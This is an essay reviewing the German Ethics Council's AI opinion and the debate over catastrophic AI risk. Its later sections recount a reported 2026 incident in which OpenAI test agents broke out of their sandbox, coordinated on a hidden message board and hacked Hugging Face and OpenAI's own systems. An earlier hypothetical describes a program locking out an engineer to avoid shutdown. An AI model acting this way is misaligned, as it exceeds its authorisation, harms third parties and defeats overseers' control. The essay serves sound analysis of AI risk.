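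The council also has a less tangible worry, that people who regularly leave decisions to machines might stop seeing themselves as in control of their own lives and take less part in public affairs. It fears that people could slowly pass "tipping points" after which nobody could intervene effectively.

The council's main example in its seventh topic, infrastructure, is Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Users who disliked his changes could move to Mastodon, a decentralised alternative, but many of the people they wanted to reach were still on Twitter. The council therefore calls for interoperability, which lets people switch systems without losing most of the old one's benefits. It also notes that some of the companies behind the big platforms sell software to schools, hospitals and public offices, so several parts of society can depend on the same few suppliers.

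The council describes the Internet as a kind of nervous system that joins many separate infrastructures into one "mega-infrastructure". An attack or a technical fault can therefore spread much further than it used to. If operators add opaque AI systems to the controls, both will be harder to detect. But the council isn't asking for less technology, and says that too little digitalisation left schools and public offices vulnerable in the pandemic.

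### Misuse, and decisions that are hard to undo

The eighth topic opens with the keyboard as an example of how early decisions can bind later users. According to the council, designers arranged the letters so that the arms of mechanical typewriters would jam less often, and people still use the layout out of habit. The council thinks such decisions deserve more attention when a technology is turning into infrastructure.

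The German Ethics Council's example of misuse is Singapore's use of contact-tracing app data in police investigations during the pandemic. Germany had chosen a decentralised design, partly to make such misuse technically difficult from the start. The Council also discusses dual use, a term that once meant a technology had both civilian and military applications and now also covers deliberate harm by criminals or terrorists. It says use and misuse are increasingly hard to separate for basic technologies such as machine learning.

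A footnote in the 2023 opinion cites the council's 2014 opinion on biosecurity, which dealt with research that could make germs more dangerous. The council therefore knew that misuse of research could kill large numbers of people.

The German Ethics Council says that developers of technologies with a large impact or wide distribution must consider long-term consequences and dual use when they begin to plan. This recommendation is the best answer to the example of the company with the training run, because someone would have to ask whether the model could help a beginner make a virus before the training started. The authorship test gives the company no reason to look for dangers until someone uses the model. The council's English summary sounds milder because it has "should" where the German has "must" and omits the phrase about the beginning of planning.

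### Keeping control when the consequences are uncertain

The most far-reaching sentence is in the second topic, where the German Ethics Council says, in the English version, that people must not use AI "at the expense of effective options to control it". Taken literally, this rules out any system that people could not stop.

The council's examples are much more ordinary. A hospital breaks the rule if it leaves diagnosis and treatment entirely to digital systems and bypasses the patient's informed consent, perhaps because it is short of staff. A public office breaks it if citizens cannot tell that software has taken over a decision, or if the takeover prevents effective checks. The council worries that institutions could break the rule without noticing, because each step makes something work better. But the rule can cover more cases than the council had in mind, and a model that nobody can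 shut down would violate it more clearly than the hospital does.

The council distinguishes responsibility for past actions from responsibility for future actions, and says that uncertainty mainly affects responsibility for future actions. This matters for catastrophes, because blaming someone afterwards does little good if the harm is permanent. The council cites a book on the ethics of risk that Julian Nida-Rümelin co-wrote, but doesn't adopt a rule from it for unlikely disasters.

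### An electricity grid

The council mentions power grids only briefly, as infrastructure that operators increasingly monitor and control over the Internet. The danger was already familiar in Germany. According to the Akademienunion's *Resilienz digitalisierter Energiesysteme* (2021), a paper from the country's academies of sciences, the mutual dependence of power and computer systems can lead to unforeseeable events, and a long, widespread blackout would soon affect other critical infrastructure.

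As an invented example, suppose a grid operator gradually hands its control room over to AI:

| Stage | What happens | What the council recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The operator orders software to balance supply and demand | Consider long-term effects and misuse at the start (topic 8) |
| First years | The software suggests each step and a controller approves it | Support human decisions, don't replace them (topic 2) |
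| Year 5 | The software acts by itself and the controllers watch | Keep effective control (topic 2); train the controllers (topic 4) |
| Year 10 | Only two suppliers are left, and their systems are incompatible | Avoid one-sided dependence; ensure interoperability (topic 7) |
| Year 12 | Attackers disable the software and few controllers can run the grid by hand | Have a plan for digital blackouts (topic 7) |

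An operator that followed all this advice would be much safer, whoever the attackers were. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours because crews could drive to the substations and close the switches by hand. If they had lost that ability, the outage could have lasted much longer.

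The example also shows why the early stages matter so much. By year 12 the operator can't quickly train controllers or create a third supplier, and a blackout plan won't help much without people who can carry it out. But in the early years the software works well and the training looks like a waste of money.

Suppose the software prevents ten local outages a year, each of which would have left 50,000 people without power for an hour. That prevents 500,000 person-hours without power every year. A two-week blackout affecting ten million people would cause about 3.4 billion. On average, the software does more harm than good if it raises the yearly chance of such a blackout by more than about 1 in 6,700, and the operator could not tell from ten years of smooth operation whether it had. The council's usual advice to watch the consequences and adapt the system is therefore weakest against rare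 disasters, and the operator has to practise for a blackout without evidence that one is coming.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their society while essential services keep running. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only gradually and no machine tries to seize power.

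Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why these systems serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people to work. They think the second matters more and is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies grow and sell coffee because people earn wages and spend some on it. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose that income unless somebody redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

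Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, with automated police that never refused an order. In culture, they argue, an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but one spread by AI systems could survive without human followers.

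People could notice the problem and use one system to repair another. For example, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Competition also makes it hard to hold back, because a company or country that insists on human workers may lose to one that doesn't. People might end up rich but with little say. In a worse outcome, they couldn't afford land, energy or food, and humanity might die out.

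This is an argument rather than a finding, and the comparison with oil states shows its limits. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive when a state has a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled while companies still needed most workers, much of the danger would disappear.

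### Authorship and influence

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite the council, but both texts describe people gradually losing something through decisions that each look sensible. The council fears that people will stop practising what machines do for them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could begin even earlier, when people stop learning a skill because they expect a machine to take it over. They also ask how to distinguish AI that usefully extends what people can do from AI that displaces human influence, an open research question very close to the council's own concerns.

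The main difference is that authorship is a person's capacity to act for reasons, while influence in their sense requires some power over what happens. For example, a former bookkeeper living on a generous state income might have more time than before, an excellent AI adviser and many things to choose from. By the council's test, AI has probably expanded her authorship. But if the government halves her income, she can't go on strike, and her vote may not help much if ministers rely on AI for their decisions. The council would count the cut as a loss once it happened, but by then she might be unable to prevent it.

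The council's preference for judging each use separately could also miss combined effects. Suppose 10,000 companies each replace their bookkeepers with reliable software and keep one person to sign the accounts. Each company might pass the test, yet together they would have removed a large source of wages and taxes. The council does want people to watch how much they delegate overall, and it asks developers to consider harm that crosses from one field into another, but it doesn't say what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

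The council's focus on how people use AI has some support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. On this account, managing the risk depends largely on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Stricter testing of models would not be enough, because even a perfectly obedient model could put a bookkeeper out of work.

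### What the recommendations would require

The favourable reading is weakest on what anyone would have to do. In the second topic, the council describes a threshold that people cross when AI no longer just improves how something works and starts to replace moral judgement. But nobody can measure that. The grid operator would need to know how many hours a month its controllers should practise, or how many suppliers are enough.

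An ethics council is not the right body to set such figures, and Kulveit and colleagues also leave the critical thresholds to future research. But the council could at least have said who should set them. It writes that losses of skill "must be carefully monitored" and that resilience "must be strengthened", but doesn't name a ministry, regulator or company responsible for either. It also didn't indicate that these harms might be more serious than the others. The press release on the opinion, carried by the science news service idw, mentions dependence and misuse in the same sentence as bias and the loss of skills.

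The council also asks little of developers. The company with the training run could meet the recommendation on dual use by writing a memo about possible misuse and then continuing. The council does not require it to test the model for dangerous abilities, tell anyone what it finds, or stop. The council's 2014 opinion on biosecurity went much further, recommending that the law require researchers to consult a commission before starting especially dangerous work. A similar rule for the most powerful AI models would have made the favourable reading far more convincing.

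Irreversible harm is the largest gap in the opinion. The council plans mainly for temporary failures, after which people can repair the system and learn from the mistake. A country can recover from most blackouts, but it cannot recall a stolen AI model once copies have spread, and people who have lost their influence over the state may be unable to regain it.

The council comes close to the problem in discussing tipping points, but on the same page it says that countermeasures appear necessary once the risk is more than a conceivable possibility. If people can pass a tipping point without noticing, they may not have evidence of the risk until it is too late. The council would have needed a stricter rule for irreversible harm, such as requiring anyone who wants to delegate a task to show first that people could take it back.

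## The case for putting present harms first

Judith Simon, the speaker of the council's working group, thinks the greatest danger from AI is already here. In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* ("AI is a very conservative instrument"), a 2023 interview with the foreign policy magazine Internationale Politik, she explained that programs learn from old data and so carry old injustices into the future. Her examples were software that forecasts who will repay a loan or commit a crime. She said the risks are greatest for people who are already disadvantaged. If she is right, the council had good reason not to give catastrophe a central place.

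Armin Grunwald, who also belonged to the working group, made a similar point in a March 2023 press release, which appears in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted people to judge each application carefully instead of "cultivating utopian expectations or fearing the demise of humans". The editors of the journal Nature were blunter that year, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debates about risk, quotes this line and describes such views as dismissive.

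### Simon on the two warnings of 2023

Simon was torn about the March 2023 pause letter. She told IP that her first impulse had been to welcome a pause, realistic or not, because she felt the technology was overrunning everyone. She had done research with some of the first signatories, but she distrusted others, such as Elon Musk, who had an AI project of his own. She also did not believe the letter's scenario of AI taking over the world, and she thought many signatories didn't believe it either and wanted to send a signal.

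She had no such sympathy for the May extinction statement, which she called "ein großes Ärgernis" (a great annoyance). She thought the people who had pushed ChatGPT onto the market were now acting as if they had nothing to do with it.

Simon and her interviewers mistook the statement for a second call for a pause. Its 22 words, which Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* prints in full, don't mention a pause. So Simon was wrong to criticise Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for demanding a moratorium on his own product. Her complaint that he talked about AI as if it were a force of nature doesn't depend on whether he demanded one.

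### Buyx, Grunwald, Nida-Rümelin and Dabrock

Alena Buyx was more receptive to the developers' warnings. She discussed them on two television programmes, which her institute, the TUM Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, summarised in an undated report, *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*. According to the report, she thought people could take the warnings as a wake-up call about challenges that already existed. She pointed out that laws were in place and more were coming, and wanted everyone involved to agree on red lines. Her examples were that AI should not replace people and that politicians should contain misinformation and dangerous applications, which is close to the council's opinion.

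According to the report, she also described AI as a technology that develops rapidly and, "to a certain extent, on its own". This is surprising because the council she chaired had rejected the idea that technology drives itself, and Simon told IP that she worried less about that possibility. But the wording is the institute's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that the chair and Simon disagreed.

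Grunwald made his remark about the demise of humans before the pause letter became news, so he wasn't replying to it. The Karlsruhe institute he headed at the time, ITAS, soon took up the subject he had seemed to dismiss. In 2024 and 2025 it studied whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence, with funding from the federal research ministry. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the team planned to review the literature, survey experts in several rounds and interview some of them about Germany. The project's leader, Reinhard Heil, also interviewed the science fiction author Karl von Wendt about uncontrollable AI for a German journal of technology assessment. Grunwald is not listed as a member of the team, so the project doesn't show that he changed his mind.

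Julian Nida-Rümelin's comments from these years are mostly about other dangers. In an interview that the London Speaker Bureau (2024) advertised, he described AI as "plagiarism machines without sources". MCML's *Alena Buyx Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026), a short notice from Munich's centre for machine learning, reports that in March 2026 he warned about technolibertarianism in the United States, roughly the belief that technology companies should be free from state control. In the same newspaper discussion, Buyx considered whether AI should make life-and-death decisions. These remarks don't show what Nida-Rümelin thought of the pause letter or the extinction statement.

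In *Why a responsible design of language models is needed*, the council's former chair, Peter Dabrock, worried about bias and about a new inequality in which better-off people read texts by human writers and everyone else reads what ChatGPT produces. He opposed demonising language models or banning them in general. But he thought an ethical assessment should ask whether a system's harms are permanent and irreversible, a question the council's opinion mostly leaves out.

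By 2025 Dabrock sounded much gloomier. Tretter (2026) summarises Dabrock's essay "Fünf nach zwölf" ("Five past twelve") in *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten*, a review of recent theological work on AI. In the essay, Dabrock describes how men such as Peter Thiel, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg use their political contacts to influence decisions and their technology to sway public opinion in favour of their allies. He calls on people to defend democracy anyway.

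Dabrock and Nida-Rümelin had thus both come to stress the power of American technology companies. Their power is a present harm, but it also endangers society as a whole and may be hard to reverse. Someone who fears that citizens will gradually lose their influence over the state, as Kulveit and colleagues do, would agree with much of what Dabrock wrote. The two camps disagree most about the risk of machines escaping control, and much less about the risk of people using machines to do so.

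### The council's later work on AI

The council itself has returned to AI several times since 2023. It held an online event on chatbots in schools in December 2023, followed by another on AI and the formation of political opinion, *Macht und Bilder* ("Power and images"; Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). Simon spoke there alongside Björn Ommer, whose team in Munich had developed the image generator Stable Diffusion.

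Simon also wrote about the technology outside the council, in *Generative KI* (2024), with Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Ulrike von Luxburg. It is a discussion paper from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, subtitled "beyond euphoria and simple solutions". Von Luxburg had advised the council in 2021 to attend to the problems AI already had.

On 11 June 2026 the council published an opinion on children and young people online, and Simon again took the lead. Bundestag President Julia Klöckner had asked whether Germany should ban social media for children. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2026), the council advised against new legal age limits and made 13 recommendations. One is that the protection of minors must take more account of the risks of generative AI. Others are to ban features that encourage excessive use, to counter the market dominance of large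 companies and to protect democracy from manipulation.

These recommendations continue the council's work from 2023, when it was already concerned about compulsive scrolling. None of them is about catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising because the council was answering a question about children and social media.

### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Simon told IP that she didn't subscribe to the scenario of AI taking over the world. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who isn't on the council, gave a reason for such doubts in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) ("Are we at the mercy of the machines"). She said language models only string words together by probability and cannot think. She compared them to a student who knows little but talks well in an exam. That is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's answers, but it helps less in predicting what later programs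 will be able to do.

A scenario can be speculative because it is very unlikely or because nobody knows how likely it is. Only the first reason would justify ignoring it. If the likelihood is unknown, someone should try to work it out, as the team in Karlsruhe did. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. That figure is little more than an educated guess, but it is far too high to dismiss without an argument.

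Simon admitted that ChatGPT's success had surprised her, although she had worked intensively on AI, and that many computer scientists she knew were surprised too. She attributed the success to the decision to give everyone free access, not to a great leap in the technology. She may be right, but their surprise is still a reason to be cautious about experts' judgments of which developments are realistic.

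A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a position between the two camps. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But it thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted the lack of signs that would give early warning.

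### Do the warnings serve the companies?

An AI company can gain from warning that its product might end the world, because investors may conclude that the product is extremely powerful. Its executives can also present themselves as the experts governments need to advise them. Simon distrusted Musk partly for reasons like these.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines the argument step by step. For it to hold, talk of existential risk would have to cause hype and investment to grow, not just coincide with their growth. The extra money would then have to distract from present harms, which doesn't follow automatically. The paper concedes that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could well cause such a distraction, but notes that companies are very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

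A warning can be true even if the people giving it have something to gain, though their self-interest is a reason to seek a second opinion from someone who doesn't share it. Some of the people who signed the two warnings were academics with no AI product to sell. The argument therefore gives the council a good reason not to copy its agenda from Silicon Valley, but it doesn't justify leaving the question unexamined.

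### Do they shift responsibility to machines?

This objection fits the council's philosophy best. If machines do not act, nobody should talk as if AI might decide to kill us while its makers only watch. Simon told IP that regulation applies to the people who develop and use AI, not to AI itself.

The theologian Nicole Kunkel, whose book Tretter reviews, makes a similar point about autonomous weapons. She would rather call them "autoregulative", because "autonomous" implies that a weapon could reflect on values and take responsibility. She fears that people will otherwise use force without feeling guilty.

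But people can warn of a danger without excusing those who create it. An engineer who says that a dam may burst isn't blaming the dam, and her warning makes it harder for the owner to claim later that nobody could have known. Much depends on the wording. The pause letter called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful models, so it addressed the people in charge. The extinction statement referred only to "the risk of extinction from AI" and didn't mention who was producing the risk, although some of its signatories were. Simon's complaint is fair against that statement, but it would not be fair against a demand that OpenAI prove its next model safe.

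### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Critics also argue that fear of a distant catastrophe distracts from discrimination, surveillance and the power of a few companies. This is partly a question of fact, and researchers have started to test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, describes the matter as contested. On one side, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out well-documented harms.

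The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich are on the other side. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

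Some participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

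The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
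| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
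| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. This happened only in May, when people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to matter somewhat less. That result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves some attention, but it did not recur in June. Based on the June figures, the true change was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a large drop in the June group is unlikely.

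The difference between May and June could be due to chance or to the experiments' design. Half the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. The May participants also rated only one statement about each kind of harm, while the June participants rated them all. The article's title is therefore a little too confident. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

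Doomsday headlines also did not seem to make participants put existential risks ahead of immediate harms. In every group of the June experiment, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought immediate harms more likely.

Some evidence suggests that even people who fear a catastrophe would do better to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They report that concern grows when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poorer mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in knowing which messages work. The three harms they highlight do not include discrimination or surveillance,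 so a campaign that followed their advice could still neglect the council's main concerns.

### What a survey can't show about governments

Attention may be scarce in institutions even if it isn't for individuals. A parliament has limited hours for debate, a ministry has a fixed budget, and a council of two dozen members can write only a few opinions at a time. A survey respondent, however, can give both kinds of harm eight points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the harms, which forces a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

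The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines, while politicians heard such warnings for months, often from company heads who visited them. No participants were recruited in Germany. Public concern is also only one influence on what institutions discuss. The German council wrote about humans and machines because Wolfgang Schäuble asked it to, and about children online because Klöckner did. Researchers would have to study letters, budgets and agendas to find out whether talk of extinction had changed such requests.

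The research ministry paid for both the Karlsruhe study of uncontrollable AI and a companion study of systemic risks, such as the effects of generative AI on society. According to ITAS, the two studies belonged to one project. At least in this case, research on the more speculative question didn't prevent research on the more immediate one, although nobody knows what the ministry would have funded otherwise.

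Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, and France followed with an AI Action Summit in early 2025. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, attributes the change in focus to a backlash after no superintelligence had appeared, and says the new American government was putting competition with China ahead of safety. If fear of extinction had been the main reason discrimination was kept off the agenda, discrimination should have moved up once that fear faded. On the foundation's account, competition became the priority instead. Much else changed in those two years, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people focused on present harms and people focused on extinction can both lose to those who want less oversight of any kind.

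### The same oversight for both?

People who worry about catastrophe often reply that the two concerns complement each other. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this claim in its title. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion "shouldn't be ‘either-or’".

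Simon's proposals support this reply, although she rejects the takeover scenario. She told IP that penalties for companies must be high enough to hurt and that the world would eventually need a global agreement. She pointed to Italy, which had used data protection law to stop ChatGPT temporarily. A regulator that can take a chatbot off the market for mishandling personal data has most of the powers it would need to stop one that helps people build weapons. It can demand documents, question engineers and impose fines in both cases.

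The powers a regulator needs to address present harms and future risks overlap more than the work does. A regulator examining a bank's lending software needs statisticians who can compare how it treats different groups, and it can start with complaints from rejected applicants. Examining a new model for dangerous abilities requires specialists in biology and computer security, who have to start before there is anyone to complain. A regulator with twenty inspectors would still have to decide how to divide them between the two tasks.

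The council could have recommended the shared powers, such as access to companies' test results and the right to stop a product, because of the present harms alone, without settling that division. The lending software would have been reason enough, and the same powers would have been available if the more speculative fears turned out to be justified.

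## Can AI escape human control without intending anything?

Judith Simon does not believe AI will take over the world. The council's philosophy seems to support her, since something without intentions can't intend to take over. But many researchers who worry about losing control of AI don't think this would require intentions. They worry about a system that is very good at reaching a goal and hard to stop, whatever goes on inside it. If they are right, machines could be dangerous even if the council describes them correctly.

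### The argument from goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that AI could escape human control in this way. Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective and make the system as good as they can at achieving it. Russell thinks people can't specify what they want completely and correctly, so a very capable machine may damage whatever they left out. He also thinks people may not be able to switch it off, because a machine that is off will fail at almost any objective, and a capable one would therefore take steps to stay on. It would do so because of the objective people gave it, not because it "wants to stay alive".

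Suppose a company tells a program to keep its website online and lets it run any command on the servers. An engineer then wants to shut the servers down for repairs. If the program ranks commands by how long the site stays up, it will rank locking her out above letting her in. The program doesn't need to dislike her or know what an engineer is. The company could forbid it to lock anyone out, but the next-ranked command might be to copy the site to a server she doesn't know about.

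Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have argued that machines will have no urge to dominate or survive unless people build one in. Russell replies that no such urge is needed, because staying on helps a machine achieve almost any goal. This answers the objection, but only for systems that can plan well and have many ways to affect the world. A chess program also loses if somebody switches it off, but it does nothing to prevent that because it can only move pieces.

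Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, build this condition into their definition of agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system is directed at goals, how intelligent it is and what it can do. They say their catastrophic scenarios involve AI systems trying to achieve their goals, not malice "like a fictional villain". Those goals may be badly specified, they write, or a system may learn a slightly different goal from the intended one but behave as intended throughout training and testing, so the difference shows only later. The researchers therefore want to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world, which is close to the council's idea of a tool.

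The council would object to words such as "trying". Yoshua Bengio, quoted in VanRullen's *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), has written that what matters is the "capabilities and intentions" of superintelligent systems. But the argument works without such words. Saying that a system has the goal of keeping a website online need only mean that, in a wide range of situations, it produces whatever commands keep the site online, which the council could accept.

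VanRullen, a neuroscientist, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and thinks existential risk rises with intelligence. He quotes a thought experiment of Russell's in which someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious, or that it never could be, doesn't change the prediction.

### What the council concedes

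The opinion already contains much of what Russell's argument requires. In its summary, the German Ethics Council allows that machines may carry out complex operations that "change the world" and deal flexibly with major challenges to humankind, denying only that they do so intentionally. It treats the difference between narrow and broad AI as one of degree, with no upper limit on ability. It also describes reinforcement learning, a common training method, in which an algorithm optimises its activity for particular goals using feedback on whether its last attempt brought it closer to them.

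The German Ethics Council's example of a strong game-playing program is MuZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. In the German text, the council warns that the usual way of talking about software, such as saying it "searches" for something, doesn't mean that it has mental states. So MuZero beats human players without wanting to win.

The council's claim that thinking can't be simulated could help it answer the concern that AI might escape control without intending to, because the claim implies a limit to how far AI can be developed. If the limit were low enough, no machine could ever escape control. VanRullen considers a similar possibility, that a system may need whatever produces consciousness in order to become highly intelligent. But the council doesn't say where its limit lies, so the only way to find out whether the limit offers any protection is to look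 at what machines can do.

### From narrow to broader

On page 105 of the German text, the council says that artificial neural networks have "so far" been directed at comparatively narrow tasks. This was already doubtful in March 2023. A page later, the council itself describes ChatGPT answering a wide variety of questions.

By 2026 the description no longer fitted the leading models. In July, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped to attack another company's servers. Investigators then used the same model to read records of the attack and write reports on it. Though it made mistakes in the second job, nobody had built it specially for either one.

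VanRullen argues that current systems still cope poorly with anything far from their training, and that they do well on more tests because developers train them on more kinds of tasks. On this view, a broad model is a large collection of narrower skills. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will soon match people in every field. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because skills in programming and breaking into computers may be enough to cause serious harm. A system that copes poorly with unfamiliar situations is also harder to test in advance.

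### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves, in this case often for days. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

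Two accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote the second.

The trouble began with tasks that seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that was stuck left a request for help where other agents could find it, and this grew into a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

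The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about an automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

This fits Russell's argument well, because Hugging Face was an obstacle to the test score the agents were pursuing. Nobody had told them to harm the company, and neither report describes any hostility towards it.

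The agents also wrote out their reasoning as they worked. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal. Another paused over similar doubts and continued after a different agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. This looks much like intention, but the council could answer that models learn from human writing and produce text that resembles it. The text was informative either way. OpenAI says its software for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if the company had used it on these tests.

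| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late in the month |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal server | OpenAI's security staff dealt with the fault, and the company restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI raised an alarm |
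| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |

The incident fits other parts of the argument less well. Both reports mainly describe agents looking for information and access rather than trying to avoid being switched off. METR describes agents that noticed they had lost access to Hugging Face and planned to wait. Some had risked failing their own task to find out something useful for the others, which an agent directed only at its own score would not do. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because training in teamwork had carried over to situations where it didn't belong. That explanation is closer to Bengio's second problem, in which a system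 learns its goal slightly wrong.

The behaviour also depended on people's choices. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. So the incident doesn't show that every capable agent will behave this way.

METR's account is also limited because its investigators had six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model involved, and had to let the company remove non-public information. They say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

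### Who lost control, and who answers for it?

Some people would call this an escape. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes agents that "escaped" OpenAI's control. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' instructions limited them to the intended weakness, so they went beyond what anyone had authorised.

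The incident was at most a temporary loss of control, which falls short of the strict definition. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and OpenAI could stop the tests once it discovered that its own agents were behind the break-in. But that discovery came nine days after the break-in. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", which is an informed guess.

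The council's supporters can attribute every important part of these events to people. OpenAI trained the models and, by its own account, rewarded some of their cheating during training. It gave them tasks that may be impossible to solve and left off protections that it uses for its customers. One of its teams saw warning signs in May, but the leaders who dealt with the server failure in July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. On this view, people have to answer for the agents just as they do for the faulty code in the driverless car, and there is no need to blame a machine.

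In 2023 the German Ethics Council described a "so far" theoretical debate about whether machines might one day operate so independently that it would seem unfair to hold their developers liable. The Hugging Face incident makes that debate less theoretical, but it is a poor example of unfair liability because OpenAI had seen similar behaviour six weeks earlier. If a company's agents did this without any warning, the case for holding the company responsible would be weaker, though it would still have chosen to take the risk.

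Both accounts are true. The council's account is better for deciding who should compensate Hugging Face and who should change their practices. But it doesn't much help someone guarding Hugging Face's servers, who needs to predict what the agents will do next and can do that best by treating them as pursuing a goal.

### Can a responsible person keep control?

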